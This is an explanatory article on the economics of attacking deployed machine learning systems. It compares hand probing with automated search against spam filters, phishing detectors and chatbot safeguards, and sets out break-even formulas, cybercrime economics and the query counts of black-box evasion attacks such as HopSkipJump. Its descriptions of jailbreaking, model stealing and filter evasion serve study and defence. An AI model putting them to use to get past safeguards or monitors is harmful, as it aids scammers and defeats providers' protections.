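# The economics of simple probing and automated search in attacks on deployed machine learning systems

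## Deployed models, queries and the ways of attacking them

Email providers use machine learning models to filter spam, security companies use them to spot phishing pages, and chatbot developers use them to block harmful requests. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Anyone these models block has a reason to look for an input that they handle wrongly. An attacker can try different wordings by hand and see what happens, or use a program to search automatically. The economics of these attacks concerns what each approach costs, what it yields and when an attacker would sensibly choose one over the other.

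The evidence on the choice between simple probing and automated search is conflicting. In most experiments, programs find working attacks more reliably than people do. But in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who get past real systems mostly use simple tactics and guesswork. This may be partly because the targets differ, since researchers usually have a model to work on, while attackers have to deal with a whole service.

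### The model and the system around it

A deployed model is a machine learning model in real use, which outsiders can reach only through the product or service built around it. Suppose a scammer wants to email a large provider's customers to say that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due. The provider's model estimates how likely the message is to be a scam, but other checks also affect whether it arrives. The provider may have required a phone number before the scammer could open an account, and a rate limit caps how many messages the account can send in an hour. A fixed rule may reject any message that links to a blocklisted address, regardless of the model's estimate, and a human reviewer may look at doubtful cases.

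Apruzzese and colleagues describe the model as "merely a single component" of such a system, and point out that some inputs never reach it because a rule for known attacks has already diverted them. Chatbot developers can also put defences around the language model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists several in its classification of attacks on machine learning, including other models that screen requests and answers, logs that can lead to a ban, identity checks and caps on the number of queries.

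The scam message must get through every layer, and when it fails, the scammer usually cannot tell which layer stopped it. The wording or the link may have been the problem, or the message may have been fine but the account only two hours old. The provider may also react differently to the same input on different occasions. It may ban the user, remove the content, demand proof that a human is present, or do nothing for the moment and keep watching. However, a system with many parts also offers many ways in. For example, a scammer who takes over a long-standing account with a good reputation may have less need to fool the text model.

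Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that research has gone wrong by ignoring the system around the model. They say published attacks tend to assume direct and unlimited access to an isolated model, which leaves out the preparatory probing that a real attacker must do and that a defender can see. Researchers who test isolated models reply that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, so it makes sense to measure the worst case. Both positions seem right, but about different questions. A test on an isolated model is good evidence of how breakable the model is, but poor evidence of what it would cost to break it in a working service.

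Security researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker sees only a system's responses, and not its code or its parameters (the numbers set in training). Many papers treat the model alone as the box, but for the scammer it is the entire mail service.

### What a query gives back

A query is one input sent to a deployed model to see how it responds, such as one of the scammer's test messages. The number of queries an attack takes depends on how much information the target reveals, as *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on detecting such attacks, notes as background.

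A score is the most useful output to an attacker. Suppose the filter reports a 93 per cent chance that the parcel message is a scam. The scammer changes one phrase and the figure drops to 88. The filter would still block the message, but the scammer now knows that the change helped, and can keep it and try another. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey that sorts published attacks by what they assume the attacker can see, reports that commercial image classification services often return such scores, though usually only for the few most likely labels.

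A bare yes or no doesn't show the scammer which changes help. The 93 and the 88 both come back as "blocked", so a message that nearly passed looks the same as a hopeless one. A change has a visible effect only if it carries the message across the threshold. Programs can still make progress by testing many small variations close to the point where the verdict flips, but this often takes up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). NIST gives a lower figure for recent black-box techniques in general, typically under a thousand queries. Either way, a long run of near-identical inputs is conspicuous.

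A chatbot's refusal is harder to interpret than a filter's decision. If the scammer asks a chatbot to write the parcel message and it refuses, the refusal may come from a separate filter or from the model's own training, and because chatbots vary their answers, the same request might succeed on the second attempt. An answer without a refusal may still be vague or useless, and somebody has to read it to find out, which isn't necessary with a filter's yes or no. The ranking is only rough here, because an attacker can learn more from a refusal that comes with reasons, or with half an answer, than from a plain "no".

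Attackers often get no response from the system they target. A scammer who emails strangers is not told whether the messages reached their inboxes, went to spam or were never delivered. A reply from a victim proves that one copy arrived, but if nobody replies, the scammer cannot tell whether the messages were blocked or the readers were wary. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when its ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why, and when any feedback may arrive late and through another system. Suya and colleagues rank having no interaction with the target as the hardest setting for an attacker, who then cannot learn from it. Such an attacker can still practise on a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the target, which researchers call a transfer attack.

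Defenders can partly control which of these situations an attacker faces by returning less detail or restricting who may send queries. But Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or give them no access. Access can also differ between attackers on the same system, since a paying customer of a security product may see verdicts that an outsider never does.

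### Hand probing and automated search

Suppose the scammer can see whether a test message passes. In hand probing, a person chooses inputs to try by guesswork, habit or knowledge of the field. The scammer rewords the opening, drops the courier's name because that helped last year, and looks at the result. A good hand prober learns from every attempt, but only as fast as one person can read and type.

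In non-adaptive search, a program tries many prepared inputs without using the responses to choose later ones. The scammer might have a program assemble five hundred versions of the parcel message from interchangeable openings, amounts and sign-offs, send them all, and keep a list of those that passed. This method is comparatively easy to build and works even when feedback comes late, but it uses as many queries on hopeless versions as on promising ones.

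In adaptive search, a program uses each response to choose its next input. If a version without the courier's name gets through, the program keeps the name out and varies something else. This should take fewer queries per success when responses are informative, but the program cannot adapt if it gets no response. Someone must also connect the program to the system's responses and define what counts as progress, which is easy when the system returns a score and harder when a chatbot replies in prose. The term automated search covers both non-adaptive and adaptive search.

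*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) draws much the same distinction between "static" attacks, which don't use the target's responses, and "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to them. It counts an attack as static even if a language model, however sophisticated, rewrites the message once before it is sent, because the target's response doesn't affect the next attempt. Some cases are still hard to classify. A scammer may use a program to send a prepared batch of messages, study the results the next morning and write a new batch by hand, so that the operation as a whole adapts to the responses even though the program does not.

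Published studies draw the line between "manual" and "automated" in different places, so comparing their figures without checking each study's definitions leads to errors. NIST uses "manual methods" to mean techniques that people devised for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, such as asking it to play a role, even though a program can send thousands of such inputs. The tests by Timm and colleagues include candidates that experts wrote and a program then ran in bulk. Many people would call this manual, but it counts as non-adaptive search under the definitions above.

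In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had only the logs of an online set of hacking challenges, so they inferred automation from behaviour. They labelled a session automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any 60 seconds, and manual if it contained ten or fewer. For less obvious sessions they used a trained classifier and then two language models as judges, and counted a session as automated if either judge labelled it so. They also counted a person who used both approaches on one challenge as automated. This last rule matters most for the economics, because the successes attributed to automation include those in which a person may have found the idea and a program only completed the attack.

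### Evasion, jailbreaking and copying

The scammer with the parcel message is attempting evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that a detector lets it through. The altered message must still work as a scam, so recipients have to be able to understand it. Machine learning researchers often use "evasion" more broadly, for any input that makes a trained model err, including a picture of a cat that a model classifies as a dog. The narrower sense is the relevant one for an attacker with something to gain.

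A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a scammer might use one to get a chatbot to write a scam message about a parcel. The jailbreak has worked once the scammer has the text, even if nobody else receives it. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it instead of searching for a new one each time.

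The third aim is to copy a model through its answers. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Grosse and colleagues use the term model stealing for copying a model's functionality without the owner's consent. The copy may be valuable in itself, and NIST notes that it can also be a step towards another attack. With a copy of the provider's filter, the scammer could test parcel messages in private as often as they liked. Making the copy takes queries too, but the copy has none of the account checks, rate limits and reviewers that surround the original.

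### What an attack costs and what it brings in

The first cost is development, which covers devising the method and building whatever tools it needs. The attacker pays this fixed cost once, however often the method is used. It is almost nothing for someone probing by hand, but may be a lot for someone building an adaptive search. The search algorithm need not be the expensive part. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who attributed the expense to engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious telltale marks.

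Each query also takes some money, bandwidth or time, though usually very little for a single harmless-looking input. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of Facebook, where a user could upload 1,000 images to an album at once.

A flagged query is one that the defender marks as suspicious. Debenedetti and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a query is flagged when the target model labels the input as bad. By that definition, a harmless picture can be flagged by mistake, and an input that successfully evades the model is unflagged. After a flag, the provider may slow down or suspend the account, or block the address the query came from. The attacker can buy new accounts, but then each flagged query may cost the price of an account. An attack that needs few queries can therefore cost more than one that needs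 many, if it gets more of its queries flagged.

The skilled work behind an attack is easy to overlook because server logs don't record it. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a count of queries leaves out the time and expertise behind them. Someone probing by hand has to do more of this work for nearly every new message, while someone who builds a search program does most of it at the start and then some repairs whenever the target changes.

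An attack can take much longer in calendar time than in hours worked. A rate limit or feedback that arrives days late can stretch an afternoon's testing over a month. A method that isn't ready until January is of little use for a parcel scam timed for the December rush, and the provider may have retrained its filter in the meantime.

Once a method exists, the marginal cost of each further working attack is the cost of the queries, lost accounts and working time it requires. Automated search typically has a higher fixed cost but a lower marginal cost than hand probing. The break-even volume is the number of working attacks at which automated search becomes cheaper.

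Attacks also differ in how much the attacker gains from each success. A scam message about a parcel earns almost nothing per inbox on average, because most people ignore it, so the scammer needs a wording that gets past the filter many thousands of times. A single answer from a jailbroken chatbot might be worth a great deal to someone who wants only that answer, but that person can't spread the cost of building a tool over many successes.

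The payoff also depends on how many times the scammer can use a wording before the provider reacts. Once the provider notices the parcel message, which heavy use probably makes happen sooner, it can block every copy, and the scammer needs a new wording. An evening of hand probing now and then is enough if each wording lasts for months, but if wordings last only hours, the scammer needs a steady supply. A program that can produce new ones with little effort then becomes more attractive, provided that the provider has blocked only the message and not fixed the weakness the program relies on.

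## Economic models of the attacker's choice

### The break-even volume

For hand probing and automated search alike, the total bill is the fixed cost plus the marginal cost times the number of working attacks. Setting the two bills equal gives the break-even volume:

break-even volume = (fixed cost of search − fixed cost of probing) ÷ (marginal cost of probing − marginal cost of search)

The dollar amounts in this example are invented. Hand probing costs nothing to set up and $200 per working attack, mostly in the prober's time. A search program costs $40,000 to build and $60 per working attack after that. Each attack it finds therefore saves $140, and the program recovers its build cost by the 286th attack. If the attacker can build the program for $2,000, perhaps because someone has published most of the code, it recovers that cost by the 15th. But if the program's flagged queries also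 cost the attacker $200 in lost accounts for every working attack, each attack costs $260 after setup, and search is more expensive than hand probing at any volume.

The marginal cost has to include failed attempts. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks on chatbots, calculates the expected cost of a successful jailbreak as the average spent per request divided by the success rate. In the example, someone probing by hand might spend $20 per attempt and succeed one time in ten, while the program spends $30 per run and succeeds half the time. A defence that halved both success rates would double the marginal costs to $400 and $120. The break-even volume would then fall from 286 to 143, because the program would save $280 per successful attack instead of $140. Some attackers would give up, but those who carried on would have more reason to automate.

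The formula compares the costs of the two methods but doesn't show whether either is profitable. If each working attack brings in $150, hand probing always loses money, and search is profitable only at 445 attacks or more. An attacker who can use only 300 would lose money either way. The project to build the search program may also fail. If half of such projects fail, the expected cost of getting a working program is $80,000, and the break-even volume between the two methods rises to 572 attacks. The attacker must also reach that volume before the defender makes the method useless.

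### Large-scale crime with few new inputs

The volume in the formula is the number of working inputs, not the number of victims, and the two can differ greatly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, reporting on a 2010 talk by Cormac Herley, an economist of cybercrime at Microsoft Research, explained that once a phishing operation has its infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N).

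A scammer can send a message to millions of people whether a person or a program found the wording. If each wording of the parcel scam lasts a month, the scammer needs twelve a year, however many people receive them. That is fewer than the 15 at which even the cheap program breaks even. A very large criminal business may therefore have little use for automated search, which would partly explain why attackers in the field seem so unsophisticated.

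Herley's main argument is that attackers who want money must make a profit on average, or E{G} − C > 0. The gain G is averaged over failures as well as successes, and the cost C includes finding victims and turning access into money. Many attacks that work in a demonstration fail this test. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally open an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

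An attacker who must spend effort on each victim also has to choose whom to attack. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in twenty to cover costs. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Wealth is an obvious sign to look for, and Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) points out that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth. An attacker who works on one victim at a time should therefore ignore nearly everyone.

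Attackers may find it harder to cash out than to break into accounts. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank can't recover. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this business. A scammer whose mules can handle fifty accounts a month gains nothing from a program that delivers five hundred. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. His evidence is old, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that Bitcoin has since changed the economics of malware by making illicit transfers easier. Still, making evasion easier helps an attacker only if evasion was the limiting step.

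### The cost of finding an input that passes

The marginal cost of search depends partly on how hard it is to find an input that gets through and still does its job. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put this problem in mathematical form. Their attacker has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch for a product, and can send test messages to see whether the filter blocks them. Every change to the ideal message has a cost, because it makes the message less effective. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The total cost is the sum of the changes, each weighted by how much it hurts:

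a(x) = Σ aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here x* is the ideal message, x is the altered one and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. Lowd and Meek define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest value of a(x) among messages that pass the filter. The attacker wants a message at or near this minimum, and doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to find one.

They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of the message and compare the total with a threshold. When the features are continuous quantities, they proved that an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, even finding out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But if every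 change costs the same, the attacker can still find a passing message at no more than twice the minimum cost.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the combination, and the longest took about 6.5 million. More than half the time, the message it found cost at most 17 per cent more than the best possible one, and in the worst case it cost 50 per cent more. These figures exclude the runs that could not start (16 per cent against one filter and 28 per cent against the other) because the program couldn't find any single change that altered the filter's classification.

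At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, the median run would cost between $9 and $261. In the earlier example, search would be much cheaper than probing by hand at $9 but more expensive at $261. A provider that suspended the test account after a few hundred messages would stop the search. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and said that knowledge of the field could greatly reduce the number of queries. Some of the hand prober's expertise would therefore also help someone build a search program.

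*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, compared attackers with and without feedback. An attacker without test queries could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, while 30 words were enough for an attacker with them. A spammer who didn't mind a longer message could therefore manage without feedback. Frequent retraining of the filter worked well as a defence in preliminary tests, and it would also give attackers less time to recover the cost of a search.

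A more recent result suggests that the lowest-cost change available to an attacker can matter more than the sophistication of the defender's model. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) gives each possible change to a phishing site a cost on an abstract scale. If half of the sites can get past a detector with one change at the lowest cost on the scale, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than that, whatever kind of model the defender uses. In every feature set examined, the lowest-cost change cost one or two units. The defender can raise this limit by removing the weak feature or making it harder to manipulate, but not just by training a better classifier on the same features. Where one low-cost change is enough, a person who knows the field may well find it by hand, so automating the search would save little.

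An attacker also has to decide when to stop trying. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, treat each attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success s and the same cost c. The attacker wants a single success worth G, like someone who needs one answer from a chatbot. With y attempts, the expected profit is

G·[1 − (1 − s)^y] − c·y

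If success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker shouldn't start when the chance of success per attempt is below about 10 per cent. The best number of attempts peaks at 3.7 when the chance is 24 per cent, then falls because an easier target needs fewer tries. Defenders can therefore deter this attacker without making success impossible, though a partial improvement in defences may at first provoke more attempts. The model assumes that attempts are independent, which suits non-adaptive search reasonably well but fits adaptive search badly, because a failed adaptive query can raise the chance that the next one works.

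### Why attackers keep old methods

Even an attacker who could profit from a new method may do better to wait. The best field evidence for this comes from ordinary software, where attackers use exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in programs. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tried to explain why criminals who attack computers in bulk use so few of the flaws open to them, about 100 out of 50,000 by one count they cite. They proposed that a new exploit is expensive at the start, while the old one continues to earn money.

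In their model there are N computers, and a share θ of them have the flaw that the attacker exploits. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so the number still vulnerable after time t is

N·θ·exp(−λt)

For example, if a million computers have the flaw and owners patch 90 per cent of them in six months, 100,000 remain after six months and 10,000 after a year. The attacker can replace this shrinking supply by paying an upfront cost C for a second exploit, but the new exploit adds only the computers that the first one could not reach. If the first reaches a share θ₁, the two together reach θ₂ and each computer is worth r, then expected revenue after the attacker introduces the second exploit at time T is

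r·N·[θ₁·exp(−λt) + (θ₂ − θ₁)·exp(−λ(t − T))]

The second term starts afresh at time T. In other words, the model assumes that nobody has patched the additional computers before the attacker gets to them. Waiting therefore doesn't use up the new targets, and it lets the attacker put off paying C. The drawback is that the new revenue also arrives later, and the attacker discounts future money at a rate δ. Allodi and colleagues balance these effects and get the best time to introduce the second exploit:

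T* = (1/δ)·log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))·(θ₂ − θ₁)·N]

The formula applies when the upfront cost is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. The delay is longer if the new exploit is expensive, and shorter if it exposes many new computers or each computer earns more. Two flaws in the same version of a program expose the same computers, so θ₂ equals θ₁ and the second exploit adds almost nothing. Allodi and colleagues therefore expected mass attackers to use one exploit per software version, to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and to wait at least about 100 days before switching to a new exploit.

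They tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first, because nobody can observe when criminals decide to build an exploit. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. It took about 800 days before a second attack was as likely to target a new flaw as the old one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent used the same exploit.

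Internet Explorer was an apparent exception to the rule of one exploit per version. The exception came from a single pair of flaws, and the code for attacking one was a rearrangement of the code for the other. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, which is consistent with the model. However, Allodi and colleagues found this explanation after seeing the data, and their results for server software were mixed.

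They also ran a regression on 2,324,500 observations to explain the logarithm of the number of computers that received a given pair of attacks. The table shows the ordinary least squares estimates from their fullest version, with and without controls for the users' location, type and exposure to attacks.

| Characteristic of the second attack | Predicted sign | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
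| Each extra year since the first attack | negative | −0.005 | −0.091 |
| Flaw is easy to exploit | negative | −0.313 | −0.464 |
| Flaw has a high impact | positive | 0.144 | 0.236 |
| Impact is higher than that of the first flaw | negative | −0.088 | −0.209 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | | 0.017 | 0.13 |

All the signs in the table match the predictions. With controls, an extra year between attacks is associated with about 9 per cent fewer computers, and an easily exploited flaw with about 37 per cent fewer. The explanation for the second result is that a cheap exploit can pay for itself on fewer computers. But easy exploits might instead have spread further, so a positive sign would have been just as easy to explain.

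The regression is fairly weak support for the model. It explains 13 per cent of the variation at best, and most of that comes from the controls. In a simpler version without controls, the effect of time had the wrong sign (0.018), and an alternative estimate of the full version gave the wrong sign for the last characteristic (0.012). With over two million observations, even tiny effects are statistically significant. The long life of old exploits is more persuasive, but Allodi and colleagues mention that it could also be because only a few people have the skill to write exploits, or because attackers struggle to find suppliers for the parts they need.

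Evidence from a criminal market suggests that price affects whether attackers use an exploit. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) studied a Russian-language forum where members traded exploits. With each doubling in price, the odds of finding an exploit in mass use roughly halved. Renting a ready-made kit for three weeks cost about $690 on average, while exploits sold on their own averaged nearly $3,000. The study covered one market with 38 packages, and the link between price and use is a correlation. Renting shows how criminals can avoid a high fixed cost. In the invented example, twenty attackers who shared the $40,000 program would pay $2,000 each, and each would break even at 15 attacks instead of 286.

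### From software exploits to machine learning

The logic of work aversion should also apply to attacks on machine learning systems. A scammer whose old wording still gets through has no reason to pay for a search program, however well the program performs in experiments. Attackers' use of simple methods is therefore weak evidence that advanced ones would fail.

The formula for decay applies less well to machine learning systems. Attackers keep earning from old software exploits because millions of owners install patches at different times. The company behind a chatbot or a large email service can change its model for everyone at once, so an attacker may lose every target in an afternoon instead of losing them gradually over months. The assumption that a new exploit keeps its full value until it is used is also doubtful, because an update may remove the weakness first. Models that people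 download and run themselves are closer to the software case, or even more favourable to the attacker, since the developer can't force anyone to install a safer version.

Allodi and colleagues also assume that keeping an old exploit working costs almost nothing, because criminals can disguise the same code in minutes. They say the dynamics could change if maintenance became expensive. Against a filter that retrains every week, maintenance may be most of the work. But a new wording for a scam costs far less than a new software exploit. In the model, attackers have little reason to delay a new attack when its upfront cost is close to zero, as with the copied Internet Explorer code. Attackers on machine learning systems might therefore change their wording constantly but rarely change their method.

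### When development becomes cheaper

Language models can reduce the cost of developing an attack, which affects whom it is worth attacking as well as which method to use. Carlini and colleagues start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, even though programs with few users are often less secure. If development becomes cheap enough, attacks on those programs become profitable too.

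Carlini and colleagues had a language model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged possible flaws in 54 of them, and human checking confirmed 19, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. An attacker would have to earn at least nine cents per user to recover the $90, before paying for the human checking and the exploit. In 2025, they judged that such attacks were probably not yet profitable, but they expected prices to fall. One small model was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and better at finding passwords in a collection of emails.

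The password test also shows that a more expensive tool can be the better choice. A conventional program found slightly more than 300 passwords in the emails at a cost of $1.50, while a language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the language model was worth using if each password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false alarms cost nothing.

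One argument is that an attacker can tolerate a tool that makes mistakes, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. This is reasonable when failures have no other consequences, but not when the target system monitors for suspicious queries, because a failed attempt may then lose the attacker an account or reveal the method.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, reach a similar conclusion about companies with poor security. They argue that many have escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, and that AI will remove this protection by lowering the cost of each further attack. In the break-even formula, though, cheaper AI can raise or lower the break-even volume. If it writes the search program, the fixed cost falls and the break-even volume falls with it. If it mainly helps a person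 think of wordings to try, hand probing becomes cheaper and the break-even volume rises.

### The outside option

So far the attacker has chosen between ways of breaking a particular system. But attackers often have what economists call an outside option, a way to get what they want without breaking that system. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a scam message usually doesn't care which chatbot writes it, so they won't spend more on breaking one model than on using another that will do the job.

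Suppose, again with invented prices, that a jailbreak costs $500 on the best-protected chatbot and $40 on a weaker one, while a person would write the message for $30. The scammer will hire the person, and will still do so if the first developer improves its safeguards enough to raise the price of a jailbreak to $5,000. Timm and colleagues' estimates of what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak do differ between models, and criminals can also buy chatbots advertised as having no safeguards. A high price on one model therefore indicates how well that model is protected, but not how much the attacker will end up paying.

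The outside option also limits the use of automated search. In the original example, search costs $60 per attack once the program exists. If the attacker can get the same result elsewhere for $100, search saves $40 per attack, and the attacker needs 1,000 attacks to recover the $40,000 spent building the program. If the alternative costs $50, building the program never makes sense, even though search would be cheaper than hand probing for 286 or more attacks.

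How much this matters depends on whether the alternative does the same job. A weaker model may write a good scam email but fail at a difficult programming task, and then the attacker may pay a lot for access to a stronger one. A scammer trying to evade a spam filter has less choice, because the filter belongs to the email provider the victims use, but could still text or call them instead.

Attackers can also choose legal work. Murphy and Stone argue that well-paid software jobs draw skilled people away from crime, since both reward many of the same abilities. An attacker's time therefore costs more where such jobs are plentiful. The $200 for hand probing in the example could be $20 where a capable prober has few other ways to earn money. Search at $60 per attack would then cost more than hand probing, however many attacks someone made.

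### Attackers with other aims

Most of these models assume that the attacker wants money and can compare costs with returns. Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers motivated by curiosity, ideology or national security. A government that wants access to one particular organisation can't switch to an easier victim, and it may accept a cost that no criminal could recover. The break-even volume matters little to an attacker that needs to succeed only once. A government may also prefer an expensive method that is less likely to be noticed.

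Allodi and colleagues allow revenue to include "kudos on hacker forums", so their model can in principle cover attackers who want status. But admiration, unlike money, may go mostly to the first person to break a famous AI model and hardly at all to the tenth, which removes the advantage of reusing an old method. A stronger safeguard can even make the target more attractive. These attackers also lose the outside option of using an easier model, because that would impress nobody.

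Hobbyists may also enjoy the work, in which case they lose nothing by spending time on it. They might probe by hand for weeks to get a result that a program could find for a few dollars, or build an elaborate program that they use once. Either choice would be a mistake for someone running a business.

Even attackers who want money may not choose as the formulas predict. Carlini and colleagues assume for simplicity that time and money are interchangeable, but a scammer with plenty of free time may not have $40,000, and can't easily borrow it for this purpose. The scammer also has to guess the marginal cost of search before building anything. Someone who has only probed by hand has little basis for that guess, and may keep doing so long after search has become cheaper.

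## Laboratory measurements of how many queries automated search needs

Most measurements of how many queries automated search needs come from tests on image classifiers. Images suit automated search because an image is a long list of numbers, and a program can change each number too slightly for a person to notice. The scammer with the parcel message has less freedom, because words can't be changed by such small amounts.

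In a typical experiment, the program starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and must alter it slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers cap the size of the change so that the program can't simply submit a different picture. Some cap the largest change to any single pixel value, while others cap the overall distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A tighter cap makes the task harder, so a query count is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

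### Search with scores

If the classifier returns a score S for the correct label, the program can work out which changes would lower it. It raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two scores:

slope for pixel value i ≈ [S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)] ÷ 2h

Here x is the image, h is a small step and eᵢ indicates that only value i changes. This estimate is called a finite difference. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. At two queries per value, estimating every slope takes 301,056 queries, and the program needs new slopes each time it moves to a new image. At a tenth of a cent per query, the first set alone would cost $301.

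Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts, such as measuring only some of the values before each move or changing many values at once in a random direction. ZOO, an attack from 2017, is one example. Its name is short for "zeroth order optimization", which means improving an input using only the model's scores and not its inner workings.

A simpler approach is to make a random change, keep it if the score improves and discard it otherwise. The Square Attack of 2020 does this with square patches of the image. Every query tests a possible solution, so the program makes no queries purely for measurement.

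In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to web pages and evaded phishing detectors built by other researchers with just 30 queries per page. They did much of the work before the first query, studying the features that published detectors rely on and designing 14 new kinds of change to a page's code that would affect those features without altering how the page looked or worked. A low query count can therefore reflect a lot of expert time spent once, in advance.

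Search with scores is also weak against a system that penalizes flagged queries. The program usually starts from the blocked input and improves it gradually, so the classifier flags nearly every query until one gets through. Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks "blatantly non-stealthy" and doubt that security systems would return detailed scores.

### Search with accept-or-reject decisions

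When the system returns only a decision, the program can start with a picture that the classifier accepts, which may look nothing like the one the attacker wants to get through. It then gradually changes the accepted picture to resemble the wanted one, for as long as the classifier keeps accepting it. Somewhere between the two pictures is a boundary where the decision changes.

The program can find the boundary by testing the midpoint of the line between the pictures, discarding the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeating. If it divides the line into 1,000 steps, it needs about ten queries. The point it finds is probably not close to the wanted picture, so the program then has to look for a better direction.

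The Boundary Attack of 2017 tries small random moves and keeps those that bring it closer. OPT, from 2018, measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, which requires a separate search for each. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump save queries by asking only one question per direction: would the classifier accept a picture there? They then combine the answers:

direction of the next move = (1/n)·Σ zᵢ·rᵢ

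Each rᵢ is a random direction, and zᵢ is +1 if the classifier accepted the picture and −1 if it didn't. A single answer gives little information, but the average over n directions points roughly the right way. RayS, from 2020, narrows the search further. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so it only has to choose the signs, and it flips them a whole rectangle at a time.

### How query counts fell between 2017 and 2020

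The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The published figures are hard to compare, however, because each attack's inventors chose their own models and caps.

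Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of the attacks on the same ImageNet classifier, using 500 test images. The table shows how many queries each attack needed to bring the median image within the cap. A query counts as flagged if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

| Attack | Year | Cap on the change | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | overall distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
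| OPT | 2018 | overall distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Sign-OPT | 2019 | overall distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | 2020 | overall distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 2020 | 8 of 255 levels per pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 2020 | 8 of 255 levels per pixel value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

In this comparison, HopSkipJump needed about 60 per cent fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, a much smaller improvement than the published figures suggest. The Boundary Attack took under 5,000 queries here, rather than 100,000. One likely reason is the fairly loose cap on overall distance. A cap of 10 lets a typical pixel value in a 224-by-224 image change by about 2.6 per cent of its full range. Debenedetti and colleagues also used some improved settings from later work.

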